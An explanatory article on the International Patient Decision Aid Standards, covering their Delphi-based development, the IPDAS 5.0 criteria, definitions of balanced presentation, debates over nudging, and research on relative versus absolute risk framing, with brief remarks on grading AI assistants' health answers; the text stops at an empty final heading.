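# Balanced-presentation standards for patient decision aids as a model for AI assistants

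## Patient decision aids and the international standards for them

A patient decision aid is a tool that states a health decision, describes the options with their benefits and harms, and helps people judge what matters to them. It may be a leaflet, a video, a website or a board that a doctor holds up. People use decision aids before or during an appointment, for choices such as whether to have a breast tumour or the whole breast removed, take a screening test for prostate cancer, or try for a vaginal birth after a caesarean. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration, an international group of researchers, clinicians, patients and policy makers, has maintained a list of criteria for these tools since 2003. The BMJ published the fifth version in June 2026.

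### What a decision aid is for

A patient decision aid suits a decision with more than one medically reasonable option, where each option has good and bad features that patients value differently. *IPDAS Voting Document* (O'Connor, Elwyn and Stacey, 2005) gave this account to the people who helped choose the first criteria. For example, two women with the same tumour and the same outlook may sensibly choose different operations because one cares most about keeping the breast and the other about avoiding radiotherapy. A good decision then requires a conversation between someone who knows the facts, usually the clinician, and the patient, who knows which features matter to them. An aid is unnecessary where one option is plainly better for nearly everybody, as antibiotics are for bacterial meningitis.

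An information leaflet may explain a disease or an operation very well without mentioning that the reader has a choice. In practice, the line between leaflets and decision aids is blurred, and financial incentives blur it further. Elwyn, Durand and Scalia (2016), in *How to ensure the quality and safety of patient decision aids?*, observed that organisations that stood to gain rewards or reimbursement for using decision aids had started to count their existing education material as decision aids.

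Clinical guidelines also differ from decision aids in that their writers distil the research into a recommendation, usually for clinicians, and put much less effort into comparing the alternatives. Most patient versions of guidelines summarise that recommendation. *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration* (Volk, Llewellyn-Thomas and colleagues, 2013) defines decision aids as tools that do not advise people to choose one option over another and do not replace the conversation with a practitioner.

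A consent form records a patient's agreement to a procedure that a clinician has already proposed, whereas a patient uses a decision aid earlier, while refusing or waiting is still an option. Under a 2012 Washington State law, a clinician who uses a certified decision aid has stronger evidence of informed consent, which a patient who disputes that consent must rebut.

### Why anyone wanted standards

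By 2003, trials had shown that decision aids change what people do as well as what they know. Stacey and Volk (2021), in *The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration*, report that fewer patients had hysterectomies or slipped-disc surgery once they knew of the non-surgical options. Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues (2006), in *Developing a quality criteria framework for patient decision aids*, also report fewer mastectomies, as patients chose breast-conserving surgery instead, and more screening for colon cancer.

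The number of hysterectomies can fall for two different reasons. Women may learn for the first time that other treatments exist and prefer them, or they may read a booklet that covers surgical complications at length and the benefits only briefly. Elwyn and his co-authors welcomed changes in uptake when an unbiased aid corrects for poor understanding or for doctors who disregard what patients want, but worried about changes that come from bias or inaccuracy. The number of operations could drop by the same amount in both cases, so someone has to inspect the aid itself to tell them apart.

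Academic institutions had developed roughly 15 decision aids by 1999. By the time of the 2006 paper, there were more than 500 from non-profit and commercial producers, and many were free online. Some cited no sources for their evidence, and others were slanted. Delegates at a conference on shared decision making in Swansea founded the IPDAS Collaboration in September 2003 to agree on what makes a decision aid good.

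### How a Delphi process works

The best basis for a list of criteria would have been trials that add or remove one component of an aid at a time, but few existed. The available trials compared whole aids with standard counselling and gave little information on which components were responsible for the effects. IPDAS therefore used a Delphi process, a method for reaching a group judgement without a meeting. An organiser sends every participant the same statements to rate alone, circulates a summary of the ratings, and then asks everybody to rate the statements again. Participants do not have to contradict a senior colleague in public, and the organiser can set a rule for what counts as agreement.

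The IPDAS version ran as follows.

1. Delegates at the 2003 conference drew up a first list of quality areas, which the organisers expanded into 12 domains and put to a mailing list of 181 academics and practitioners.
2. Twelve panels, with 50 experts between them, each wrote an evidence report on one domain. The organisers drafted criteria from the reports, consulted on them, had a plain-language specialist edit them and ran a pilot. They ended with 80.
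3. They invited 212 people who already knew something about decision aids. Of these, 122 took part: 77 researchers, 21 patients, 14 policy makers and 10 health practitioners.
4. Each participant read a short summary of the evidence on a domain and then rated every criterion in it from 1 (not important) to 9 (very important).
5. In a second round, 104 of the 122 saw the first-round results and rated everything again, along with three new criteria that had come out of the written comments.

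Researchers made up nearly two thirds of the raters, so a plain median would largely have reported their opinion. The organisers instead calculated what they called an equimedian. For each group they took the share of members who rated a criterion at *x* or lower, F(*x*), and then averaged the four shares with equal weight:

F(*x*) = ¼ [F(*x*) for researchers + F(*x*) for patients + F(*x*) for practitioners + F(*x*) for policy makers]

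The equimedian is the rating at which this average reaches one half. If all 77 researchers rated a criterion 5 and the other 45 people rated it 8, for example, the ordinary median would be 5. The averaged share would be 0.25 at a rating of 5 and 1 at 8, so the equimedian would be 8.

IPDAS kept a criterion if its equimedian fell between 7 and 9 and the raters did not disagree. Disagreement meant that at least 30% rated the criterion 1 to 3 and at least 30% rated it 7 to 9. No criterion showed such disagreement, and the 74 of 83 that were kept became the IPDAS checklist. Patient stories and the use of trained coaches caused the most argument. The researchers tended to give lower ratings than the other groups, but leaving out any one group would not have changed the overall list.

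The organisers of the vote conceded that many participants were not independent of the research agenda and may already have favoured decision aids. They also asked only how important each criterion was, not whether anyone could measure it or afford to meet it. The ratings did little to separate the criteria, since 41 of the 83 got the top score of 9. A developer with a limited budget could learn from the checklist what an ideal aid would contain, but very little about what to do first.

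### From a checklist to minimum standards

A checklist of this sort records only whether an aid meets each item. *Assessing the Quality of Decision Support Technologies* (Elwyn, O'Connor and colleagues, 2009) describes how 25 members of the collaboration turned it into a scoring instrument, IPDASi, so that aids could be compared. They dropped items that did not apply to every aid and merged the items on balance into those on information, which left 47 items in 10 dimensions. Nine of the items concern only tests and screening, so raters score an aid about treatment on the other 38. Trained raters mark each item from 1 (the aid totally fails to address the issue) to 4 (it addresses the issue clearly and comprehensively), with no neutral midpoint. The marks are converted to a scale of 0 to 100, and the overall score is the mean of the dimension means, so the single item on plain language counts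 as much as all eight on information.

Eight raters tried it on 30 aids, with one rater in Britain and one in North America scoring each aid. The scores ran from 33, for a guide to prostate cancer screening, to 82, for a booklet on genetic testing for breast and ovarian cancer. The raters agreed well on the overall score, with an intraclass correlation of 0.80 (1 is perfect agreement).

An average has a drawback for deciding whether an aid is safe to hand out, because high marks in one dimension can make up for a blank in another. Health systems in several countries were by then interested in certifying aids, which requires a minimum standard. So IPDAS ran another Delphi vote on the 47 items, this time asking whether an aid would risk harmful bias, and so damage patients' decisions, if the item were missing or of low quality. This sorts items differently from a rating of importance. For example,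 a worksheet of questions for the doctor may be very useful, but leaving it out doesn't mislead the patient.

According to *Toward Minimum Standards for Certifying Patient Decision Aids* (2013), 101 people voted in the first round and 87 in the second. (Stacey and Volk, looking back in 2021, give 127 participants from 16 countries.) A panel of 11 experts then weighed the votes together with the voters' comments, the scores from the original Delphi and the experience of four trained raters. They cut the 47 items to 44 and sorted them into three categories:

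| Category | Items | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying criteria | 6 | The aid must meet all of them, or it is not a decision aid |
| Certification criteria | 6, plus 4 for screening | At least 3 out of 4 on every one |
| Quality criteria | 28 | Same 4-point scale, no pass mark |

The six general certification criteria covered equal detail for good and bad features, citations, a publication date, an update policy, the uncertainty around probabilities, and the source of funding. Most of these give readers information they would need to check an aid, but the standards themselves cover only how developers made the aid and how it supports a decision. Its clinical content needs a separate appraisal, because an aid could meet every criterion and still give the wrong survival figures.

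### IPDAS 5.0

The collaboration updated its evidence reviews in 2013 but did not change the criteria. For the next update, which began in 2018, the steering committee also asked its review teams to recommend changes to the criteria, and 105 contributors from 11 countries published the results in 2021. The proposals for version 5.0 came from those reviews and a 2024 update of the Cochrane review of decision aid trials. Voting closed on 15 March 2024, according to the IPDAS Collaboration's *What's New* page. The full paper, *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* (Volk, Lewis and colleagues, 2026), reports two rounds of voting by 202 people from 26 countries, including patients, policy makers, researchers and clinicians who do research.

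The voting rule is stricter than the 2006 rule in that any one of the four voter groups can block a change. Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025) explain in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)* that a proposed change needed 66% agreement on its importance within each group. For an essential criterion, 66% also had to agree that it was essential for reducing the risk of harmful bias. Under the equimedian, three groups could carry a criterion over the objections of the fourth, as in the invented example above. The ballot covered only proposed changes, so older criteria that nobody proposed to alter carried over.

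Three proposals failed: an expiry date on every aid, gender-neutral terms, and evaluative labels, which mark a figure as good or poor. The committee also renamed certification criteria "essential" and quality criteria "enhancing", but kept "qualifying" for the top tier.

A tool has to meet all seven qualifying criteria to count as a decision aid:

- It describes the health condition.
- It states explicitly what the decision is.
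- It identifies the people it is meant for (new in 5.0).
- It lists the options, including waiting or doing nothing where that is relevant.
- It describes the benefits of the options.
- It describes their harms.
- It asks people which benefits and harms matter most to them, or else describes what the consequences are like to live through, physically, psychologically and socially.

Balance is absent from these seven. A thoroughly slanted booklet can be a decision aid under IPDAS 5.0; it is a bad one, and the ten essential criteria exist to catch it:

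- It rests on the best available evidence, which should apply directly to its users where possible (new).
- It describes how potential users took part in designing or refining it (new).
- It shows the good and bad features of the options in a balanced manner.
- It states clearly where the money for its development came from.
- It gives complete citations for its evidence.
- It carries a production or publication date.
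- It explains when or how its developers will update it.
- For screening, it describes what the test is supposed to measure.
- For screening, it describes what follows from finding something that would never have caused problems if nobody had looked.
- For screening, it describes the possible next steps after a positive and after a negative result.

The total happens to be ten, as in 2013, although the criteria changed. Two general criteria were added, one on the uncertainty around probabilities moved down to the enhancing tier, and a single screening criterion on next steps now replaces two.

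The remaining 54 criteria are enhancing, meaning desirable but optional. They cover readability, the developers' financial interests, help with clarifying values, and evidence that the aid improves decisions. They also include every specific rule on presenting risk figures, such as using the same denominator for each option. On a plain reading, an aid can therefore satisfy both upper tiers without containing any numbers or having been tested in a trial. Much of the research on how to inform patients fairly concerns these optional criteria.

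People now ask AI assistants the same questions, such as whether to have an operation or whether a screening test is worth it. A reply may set out options, benefits and harms much as a decision aid does, and could sway the choice in the same way, but no panel has reviewed it before the patient reads it. The IPDAS criteria are short statements that a rater can check against a text. Developers already grade model answers against similar lists, so people ask whether the IPDAS criteria could be used to grade those answers too. Some criteria fit badly, because an answer written on the spot has no publication date and no patients have tested a draft of it.

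## What counts as a balanced presentation

IPDAS 5.0 requires an aid to show the good and bad features of the options "in a balanced manner". Raters need some idea of what balance is before they can check for it, but until 2013 the standards offered little help. The 2005 background chapter on balance did not define the term. It only implied that balanced information does not inadvertently push a reader towards or away from an option. That describes the purpose of balance but gives developers little guidance on what to include.

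### Two definitions

Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues (2013), in *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids*, collected 40 articles, found that 12 defined balance explicitly or implicitly, and merged those 12 definitions into one. For the next IPDAS update, Martin, Andersen and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids*, repeated the search and added a second one. They kept 64 articles, 13 of which defined balance, and wrote a longer definition.

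| Part | Abhyankar and colleagues | Martin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | All relevant options, with their risks, benefits, uncertainties, procedures and consequences | The condition and all relevant options, with features, benefits, harms and procedures |
| Neutrality | Equal weight on positive and negative information, and no value judgements | Objective and unbiased, favouring no option over another |
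| Content and format | Both, including page layout and the way an aid expresses risks | Text and visual information |
| Evidence | Not in the definition | Evidence-informed and transparent |
| Effect on the reader | People can process the information without bias | People can focus on the important elements and process them |

Completeness and neutrality are separate qualities, and a decision aid can have one without the other. A booklet on back pain might discuss surgery and painkillers even-handedly but never mention physiotherapy. Another might cover all three but favour one by calling it "modern". Format can also make an aid unbalanced when its content is not. If the benefits of an operation appear in a large coloured chart and its harms in a dense paragraph underneath, many readers will remember only the chart, even though nothing is missing or false.

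The 2021 definition also asks for "salient" information, which can conflict with its requirement that information be "complete". *Providing information about options in patient decision aids* (Feldman-Stewart, O'Brien and colleagues, 2013) pooled 14 trials and found that more detailed aids raised knowledge scores by only 5 points out of 100 compared with simpler ones. In one trial of patients with low literacy, the aid with less information and plainer language produced higher scores. So a developer has good reason to omit some information or make it less prominent, and in doing so decides for the reader what is important.

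### Why presentation should matter at all

Only six of the 40 articles in the 2013 review gave a reason for requiring balance, and none named a theory. Abhyankar and colleagues therefore supplied one from psychology. People have a limited capacity to take in, store and weigh information, and they cope using two kinds of strategy. Systematic processing means working through every consequence of every option, judging how likely and desirable each one is, and trading them off. Heuristic processing means using shortcuts, such as settling on the first option that seems satisfactory or screening out information after a first impression.

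Processing information systematically is slow and tiring, so people tend to use shortcuts when a decision involves uncertainty or difficult trade-offs, as most decisions with aids do. When people use shortcuts, they rely more on how a page presents its facts than on the facts themselves, so two aids with the same facts presented differently could lead the same person to different choices. People also tend to ignore missing information, so an option will look better than it is if the aid leaves out its harms.

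The argument is plausible, but much of it comes from general research on judgement. Martin and colleagues found only eight studies that examined how aids might introduce bias. If the argument is right, perfect balance is also unattainable, as Abhyankar and colleagues concede, because a developer has to put one option first and express a risk in some form.

### From "equal detail" to "a balanced manner"

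The 2013 minimum standards were more concrete. An aid had to show negative and positive features "in equal detail (using similar fonts, sequence, and representation of statistical information)", according to *Development of a decision guide to support the elderly in decision making*. The guide described in that paper helps older people choose where to receive care, and only one of its three versions met the criterion. IPDAS 5.0 replaces this wording with "a balanced manner (e.g., neutral, unbiased, non-directive, complete)". Stacey and colleagues mark the criterion as revised but give no reason.

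Two raters could apply most of the old wording by comparing type sizes, counting the lines on each side and checking whether the harms came with figures if the benefits did. But an aid slanted by a missing option or by warmer language about one side could still pass. A fair aid could also fail because one drug has a longer list of known effects than another, and its developer might then pad the shorter list. The new wording covers omissions and tone, and doesn't penalise lists of unequal length.

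Defining a balanced presentation as "complete", "neutral", "unbiased" and "non-directive" gives a rater little guidance on where to look. "Neutral" and "unbiased" are nearly synonyms of "balanced", so they add little. A rater can check "non-directive" by searching for a recommendation, and "complete" by comparing the aid with a list of the options, if someone has drawn one up. Raters have to use their own judgement for the rest.

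An early use of the new criteria suggests that this judgement may be lenient. In *Appraising the Quality of Patient Decision Aids for Brain and Heart Health* (2026), 96% of 51 aids met the balance criterion, the highest share for any of the seven essential criteria that apply to all aids. Only 76% stated their funding source and 67% an update policy. Nearly all of these aids may really be balanced, or raters may pass anything that doesn't look slanted. Scoring the same aids under the old wording would help to tell which.

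Anyone grading an AI assistant's answers faces the same choice. A short program can count how many words an answer spends on each option and check whether it gives numbers for both sides. A model asked whether the answer is "balanced" will apply whatever notion of balance it learned in training, so a high pass rate would be as hard to interpret as the 96%.

### Asking users whether an aid is balanced

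Most attempts to measure balance have asked the people who use the aids to rate it. Abhyankar and colleagues found ten studies with at least ten respondents, and all ten asked patients or other users, usually on a five-point scale. Some studies asked how far people agreed that the presentation was balanced, and others asked how far it leaned towards one option. The share who found the aid completely balanced ranged from 16% to 96% across the studies.

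| Decision the aid covered | Respondents | Called it balanced | Options side by side? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancer screening (video) | 106 | 16% | Unclear |
| Bowel cancer screening, adults with low education | 334 | 48% | No |
| Low back pain (videodisc) | 239 | 56% | Unclear |
| Mammography at age 40 | 117 | 57% | No |
| Prenatal testing | 38 | 71% | Yes, with figures |
| Preventing cardiovascular disease | 16 | 80% | Yes, with figures |
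| Ovarian cancer with a rising blood marker | 19 | 89% | Yes, arguments only |
| Blood test for prostate cancer | 468 | 94% | Yes, arguments only |
| Radiotherapy for prostate cancer | 150 | 95% | Yes, with figures |
| Prostate cancer treatment | 153 | 96% | Yes, with figures |

A side-by-side display is a grid with the options across the top and their consequences down the side. The cells may hold figures, such as how many people out of 100 have each outcome, or only descriptions and reasons. All six aids with such a grid scored above 70%, and the other four scored 57% or lower, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.001). The reviewers could not show that grids with figures do better than grids without them.

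This evidence supports grids less strongly than it appears to. None of these studies randomised readers to the same aid with or without a grid. The ratings come from different people reading about different decisions, and three of the four low-scoring aids dealt with breast or bowel cancer screening, where people may expect health services to encourage screening. Abhyankar and colleagues warn that the results concern only perceived balance, not the balance of the content. A neatly aligned grid could still list five harms of surgery and only one of radiotherapy. IPDAS 5.0 includes side-by-side comparison as an enhancing criterion, which seems about right for evidence of this quality.

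The lowest figure in the table comes from an experiment that shows how much a rating can depend on things other than the aid. In *Should a colon cancer screening decision aid include the option of no testing?*, Griffith, Fichter and colleagues (2008) showed 106 adults one of two versions of a 35-minute video. Only one version included clips of two men, a physician who had chosen screening for peace of mind and a health services researcher who had decided the small benefit wasn't worth the effort. The researchers assigned people by sex and availability, not at random.

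Viewers rated the video on a scale from 1 (strongly in favour of screening) through 3 (neither for nor against) to 5 (strongly against). The version with the clips averaged 1.8 and the version without them 1.6. In both groups only 16% called the video balanced, and most of the rest thought it favoured screening. The clips, in which a researcher explained why he had refused the test, barely changed the ratings, but they made viewers find the video less clear. Knowledge and interest in screening did not differ between the groups.

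Both videos may have been slanted. Or viewers may have correctly noticed that the evidence favours screening, which a US government advisory panel recommended for adults aged 50 to 75, and reported that as the video's opinion. The question they answered cannot distinguish between these explanations. Also, 72% of participants were already up to date with screening, so most had made the decision before they saw the video.

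High ratings have problems too, because readers can't notice that an option is missing if they have never heard of it. And if the psychological argument for balance is right, a slanted layout works through shortcuts that people use unconsciously, so they can't reliably report whether it influenced them. IPDAS 5.0 partly addresses these problems by including evidence that *undecided* patients found the information balanced among its enhancing criteria. Undecided patients have less of a position to defend, but they are no better at noticing what the developer left out.

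Asking patients to rate a decision aid's balance remains common. Aoki, Takaesu and colleagues (2023), in *Development and acceptability of a decision aid for anxiety disorder considering discontinuation*, tested a Japanese booklet on whether to stop taking benzodiazepines, sedatives that can cause dependence, with 21 patients from their own university hospitals. The results section reports that 95% found the booklet well balanced, while the abstract reports 86%, a difference of two patients. The paper also reports that the final booklet met every 2013 certification criterion, including the one on equal detail. Such patient ratings cannot show whether a pharmacologist and a psychotherapist would each have found their treatment fairly described.

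Martin and colleagues, who counted 42 studies that measured balance, recommend judging it by more than patients' opinions. They suggest using experiments to test whether new components of an aid introduce cognitive bias, and asking both patients and subject experts with a range of perspectives. Experiments can detect influence that readers don't notice, because a researcher can vary one feature and see whether choices shift, while experts can identify omissions.

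### Hard cases

If one treatment cures 90 patients in 100 and another cures 40, with similar side effects, an aid that makes them look equally good misleads people. This is false balance, which means presenting two positions as equal when the evidence favours one. The instruction to put equal weight on positive and negative information can lead to false balance if a developer applies it to the overall impression. It is better read as a rule about method, under which the developer looks as hard for the stronger treatment's harms as for its benefits, reports both in the same way, and lets the reader see that one treatment is better. The 2021 phrase about not favouring an option needs the same reading, because the evidence itself can favour a treatment.

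Decision aids mostly avoid this problem by keeping to decisions with more than one reasonable option. For tests and treatments with high benefit and low risk, Abhyankar and colleagues suggest a different kind of tool, which aims at informed uptake and might be called a "health promotion tool". This leaves open who sorts decisions into the two groups. Bowel screening fits both, because official advice favours it but it lowers a person's chance of dying of bowel cancer by only one or two percentage points, which some people reasonably think isn't worth the trouble. An AI assistant has a harder task because nobody sorts its questions beforehand. It may have to recommend a treatment plainly in one conversation and lay out two operations without preferring either in the next.

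Whether aids should include the option of doing nothing is also disputed. According to Feldman-Stewart and colleagues, the law in most jurisdictions makes clinicians responsible for ensuring that patients understand all the available tests and treatments, including doing nothing. Supporters of including it also appeal to patient autonomy and argue that a two-sided case is more credible. Opponents reply that patients can always decline, and that an expert who presents refusal as a viable choice may deter people who would otherwise have accepted. IPDAS 5.0 requires aids to list "wait and see" only "if relevant", which leaves developers to decide whether to include it.

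Abhyankar and colleagues sensibly suggest describing what happens without treatment, even where nobody would recommend going without it. An aid on a burst appendix, for example, can explain what untreated appendicitis does without presenting no treatment as an option. This also gives readers a baseline, because a treatment's benefit is the difference it makes compared with no treatment.

Refusing one treatment also rarely means doing nothing. Gheondea-Eladi (2019), in *Patient decision aids*, drew 20 published aids as decision trees, diagrams in which every option and later event gets its own branch. Twelve of the 20 had branches that the aid did not cover, and some grouped several different options under "do not take" or "do not do". A person who turns down a cholesterol drug, for example, might change their diet, try another drug or wait a year and test again. An aid that offers only "take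 it" or "don't" leaves out these alternatives, even if it is neutral between the two options it presents.

Neither definition says what to do when one option has eight trivial harms and the other has one serious harm. For example, a tablet might cause a dry mouth, a rash, headaches and five other minor problems, while an operation carries a small risk of stroke. If each harm gets equal detail, the tablet gets eight lines and the operation gets one, so a reader who counts lines will think the tablet is worse. A side-by-side grid has the same problem, with eight rows for the tablet and one for the operation. Grouping the minor harms in a single row makes them easier to compare with the stroke, but it hides the rash from a patient who would mind it a great deal.

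The 2021 definition would let the developer direct attention to "important elements". But patients differ about what is important, and their priorities often differ from their clinicians'. Feldman-Stewart and colleagues give the example of men with early prostate cancer who worry about it spreading. Some want to know how likely that is, and others want to know where it would spread, because they fear a tumour in the brain more than one elsewhere. In the same review, they say aids should state the severity of each harm as well as its likelihood. If an aid does that for all nine harms, the length of the list matters less, though it probably still matters.

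### Leaning against a bias the patient already has

The last hard case is a patient who arrives with a misconception. Some researchers argue that an aid should then be unbalanced on purpose. Blumenthal-Barby, Cantor and colleagues (2013), in *Decision aids*, argue that balance should not always be a goal and identify three situations where a nudge is more ethical. A nudge is a way of presenting a choice that steers people in a predictable direction without removing any option. According to a summary in Medical News Today, two of the situations are bowel cancer screening and early-stage prostate cancer, where active surveillance (regular checks, with treatment only if the cancer progresses) is viable but often not offered.

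The argument is that the patient's final judgement should be balanced, and that a leaflet is only a means to this. If a man has just heard a surgeon talk only about surgery, an even-handed leaflet may leave him still favouring it. A leaflet that leans the other way might balance his view. It could put the neglected option first, describe habits of medical practice that the evidence doesn't support, or report what other patients with similar concerns chose.

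In their 2013 review, Abhyankar and colleagues reply that presenting every option fully already works against bias, because it makes people attend to what they had overlooked. Blumenthal-Barby and Volk co-wrote the review, although both had also signed the paper in favour of nudging. The reviewers acknowledge that nobody has established whether full presentation is enough. They add that an aid can address misconceptions in a separate section, which keeps the main comparison even. IPDAS 5.0 supports this position by including "non-directive" in its explanation of balance.

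People outside the IPDAS circle seem fairly accepting of nudging. In *Perspectives on using decision-making nudges in physician-patient communications* (2018), 89 trainee doctors and 336 laypeople read about a patient with advanced cancer choosing between chemotherapy and hospice care. Both groups rated a doctor who nudged more favourably than one who didn't, whether or not a mistaken judgement had influenced the patient. This is awkward support for the argument above, which justifies leaning only when there is an error to correct. Several of the critical care physicians interviewed for *Critical Care Physicians' Perspectives on Nudging in Communication* (2025) thought nudges helpful where the clinical picture was clear, but worried about autonomy and consent in "gray areas". Decision aids are made for grey areas, so these worries apply fairly strongly to them.

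A slanted presentation can also leave information out. *Decision aids for thrombolytic therapy in acute ischemic stroke* (2026) scored nine aids about clot-dissolving drugs, including a manual designed to put positive information first. That manual failed three of the six qualifying criteria, so it did not count as a decision aid under the 2013 standards. None of the other eight failed more than one criterion.

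Blumenthal-Barby has since made the more modest point that nudges are unavoidable to some extent, as Kusterbeck reports in a newsletter for clinicians. This is hard to deny, since every page has a first item. It gives developers a reason to find out which options their page nudges people toward, but it doesn't show that they should choose which options to favor.

A leaflet also can't be adjusted to what each reader already knows. One that favours surveillance may correct the impression of a man whose surgeon never mentioned it, but it will bias a man who already knew about it. A separate section on common misconceptions is safer, because the second man can skip it. A clinician can do better by asking what the patient has already heard and correcting only that. An AI assistant can ask too, which removes much of the reason to favour one option in its answers, but an assistant that guesses at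 the patient's bias without asking would have the same problem as the leaflet.

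## Absolute risk, relative risk and mismatched framing

An aid can list every option in neutral language and still favour one through its numbers. One way this happens is mismatched framing, which means giving benefits in one risk format and harms in another. Suppose that out of 100 people who go without an invented drug, 4 have a heart attack within ten years and 1 has a serious bleed. Out of 100 similar people who take it, 3 have a heart attack and 2 have a serious bleed. A leaflet could report this as "25% fewer heart attacks, 1 more bleed per 100 people" or as "twice the bleeding, 1 fewer heart attack per 100 people". Both versions are accurate, but the first makes the benefit look larger and the second makes the harm look larger.

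### The formulas

*C* is the risk without treatment and *T* is the risk with treatment. The absolute change in risk is *C* − *T* for the benefits and *T* − *C* for the harms, where treatment raises the risk.

| Measure | Formula | Heart attacks | Serious bleeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute risk reduction (or increase) | *C* − *T* | 4% − 3% = 1 percentage point lower | 2% − 1% = 1 percentage point higher |
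| Relative risk | *T* ÷ *C* | 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 | 2 ÷ 1 = 2 |
| Relative risk reduction (or increase) | (*C* − *T*) ÷ *C* | 1 ÷ 4 = 25% lower | 1 ÷ 1 = 100% higher |
| Number needed to treat (or harm) | 1 ÷ (*C* − *T*) | 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 | 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 |

If 100 people take the drug for ten years, one avoids a heart attack and one has a bleed that would not otherwise have happened. For the other 98 or so, the drug changes neither outcome.

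The absolute reduction equals the baseline risk multiplied by the relative reduction (here 4% × 25% = 1%), so a relative figure alone does not show the baseline. *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well*, a short paper on how doctors describe treatment effects, compares a drug that cuts deaths from 2% to 1% with one that cuts them from 40% to 20%. Both halve the risk, but the second saves twenty times as many people.

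Using relative figures for both benefits and harms doesn't avoid the problem. The invented drug would then offer "25% fewer heart attacks and 100% more bleeding", and the bleeding would look four times as large as the benefit, although the drug prevents as many heart attacks as it causes bleeds. The smaller the baseline, the more a relative figure magnifies the change, and harms often have smaller baselines than the disease being treated. Only absolute figures put the two sides on one scale, but they don't settle the choice, because a reader may mind a heart attack much more than a bleed, or the reverse.

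Relative figures also depend on which outcome the writer counts. The drug lowers the chance of a heart attack by 25% but raises the chance of avoiding one from 96 in 100 to 97 in 100, a relative increase of only 1%. The absolute difference is one person in 100 either way.

### Experiments on patients and clinicians

Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) pools experiments published up to October 2007. It covers 35 studies with 83 comparisons, some in health professionals and some in the public. Because the studies used different scales, the review reports each result as a standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. A positive number in the table means the format named first scored higher.

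| Comparison | Understanding | Perceived size of the effect | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative v absolute reduction | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Relative reduction v number needed to treat | 0.73 | 1.15 | 0.65 |
| Absolute reduction v number needed to treat | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.05 |

A difference of 0.66 in persuasiveness is fairly large. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person who read a relative figure was more persuaded than about three quarters of those who read the absolute one. The persuasiveness estimate is fairly precise (95% confidence interval 0.51 to 0.81), much more so than the one for perceived size (0.03 to 0.79). Relative figures persuaded people more without clearly improving their understanding of the effect, but the interval for understanding is wide enough to allow a difference in either direction.

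The reviewers lowered their rating of the evidence's certainty to moderate because results varied between studies and because the studies measured stand-ins such as perceptions and intentions. No study measured what people went on to do.

Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, asked 2,978 internet volunteers to imagine that a doctor had offered them statins, to be taken daily at $50 a month. Each volunteer first rated on a 100-point scale how bad it would be to get heart disease, to pay the money and to take the daily pill. The researchers then randomly assigned the volunteers to one of six descriptions of the same benefit, a 30% relative reduction in a ten-year risk of 6%. One group saw the relative reduction, and the other five saw absolute formats, including the number needed to treat and the number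 of tablets patients must take to prevent one case (365,000 for the hypothetical drug).

Of those who saw the relative figure, 74% chose the statins, compared with between 51% and 56% in the five absolute groups. The odds of accepting were 2.4 times as high with the relative format (interval 1.8 to 3.2).

Carling and colleagues subtracted the ratings that volunteers had given beforehand for cost and pill-taking from their rating for heart disease, to score how much each person's own values favoured statins. People with higher scores chose statins more often in every group, so the relative format did not stop people from acting on their values. But it raised acceptance by about 20 percentage points across the range of scores. Their model predicts that 66% of people at the lower quartile would accept after reading the relative figure, and that 63% at the upper quartile would accept after reading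 an absolute one. The wording therefore moved choices about as much as the difference between a person with little reason to want the drug and a person with a good deal of reason.

The volunteers' confidence in their decision did not differ reliably between the groups, and 78% of those who saw the relative figure rated their understanding highly, against 73% of those who saw the absolute reduction. When they later saw all six formats, 30% preferred the relative one, nearly as many as the 31% who chose the most popular format, a count of people affected out of a whole group. Asking these readers whether the information was clear would not have revealed a problem with it.

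The trial has limits. The choice was hypothetical, 63% of the volunteers had at least 17 years of education, and recruitment stopped well short of the target of 750 or more per group. The volunteers were asked about drawbacks in money and effort, so the trial did not test the effect of presenting benefits and harms in different formats.

Later research has mostly agreed. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 studies in lay people. Seventeen results, including Carling's, compared how relative reductions and absolute figures affected what people intended to do. The relative format produced stronger intentions in 14 of these, and there was no significant difference in the other three. The reviewers graded this evidence as strong. They also found that adding a relative reduction to a pair of absolute percentages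 made a treatment seem more effective. An aid that gives both formats for the benefit but only the absolute format for the harm is still mismatched.

Medical training doesn't seem to protect against any of this. Akl and colleagues found no overall difference between professionals and the public. I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit; doctors just as prone as patients* (2011) describes a study in which researchers expected doctors not to be misled by a relative reduction given without a baseline, but the doctors proved as susceptible as the patients. Absolute figures also slanted people's choices. When people read what proportion of patients survived, their odds of judging the treatment favourably fell by more than half. The researchers had expected doctors, at least, to work out the number of deaths from the number of survivors.

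The number needed to treat is popular with doctors but a poor choice for patients. *Strategies for communicating scientific evidence on healthcare to managers and the population*, a review of reviews and guidance, includes research in which 80% of participants agreed that a drug was beneficial, whatever its number needed to treat. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a primer for developers of decision aids, warns that the format may make a treatment look more effective, while the Cochrane figures above show that it makes the effect look smaller. Both sources found that people understand it poorly, which is reason enough to leave it out.

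Even two absolute formats can affect readers differently. Benda and colleagues found moderate evidence, from two results, that people worry less about a side effect when they read a baseline and an addition ("10 in 100, plus 3 more") than when they read two totals ("10 in 100 against 13 in 100"). So a leaflet on the invented drug could give the heart attacks as totals and the bleeding as "1 more", which would probably make the harm feel a little smaller without using a relative figure.

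These experiments do not show what share of people *should* accept the statins. If 74% accept with one wording and 53% with another, wording affects the choice, but either figure could be closer to what people would choose with perfect understanding. The case for absolute figures therefore rests partly on the Cochrane reviewers' argument that relative values alone do not allow a fair comparison of benefits with harms.

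### How often the formats are mixed

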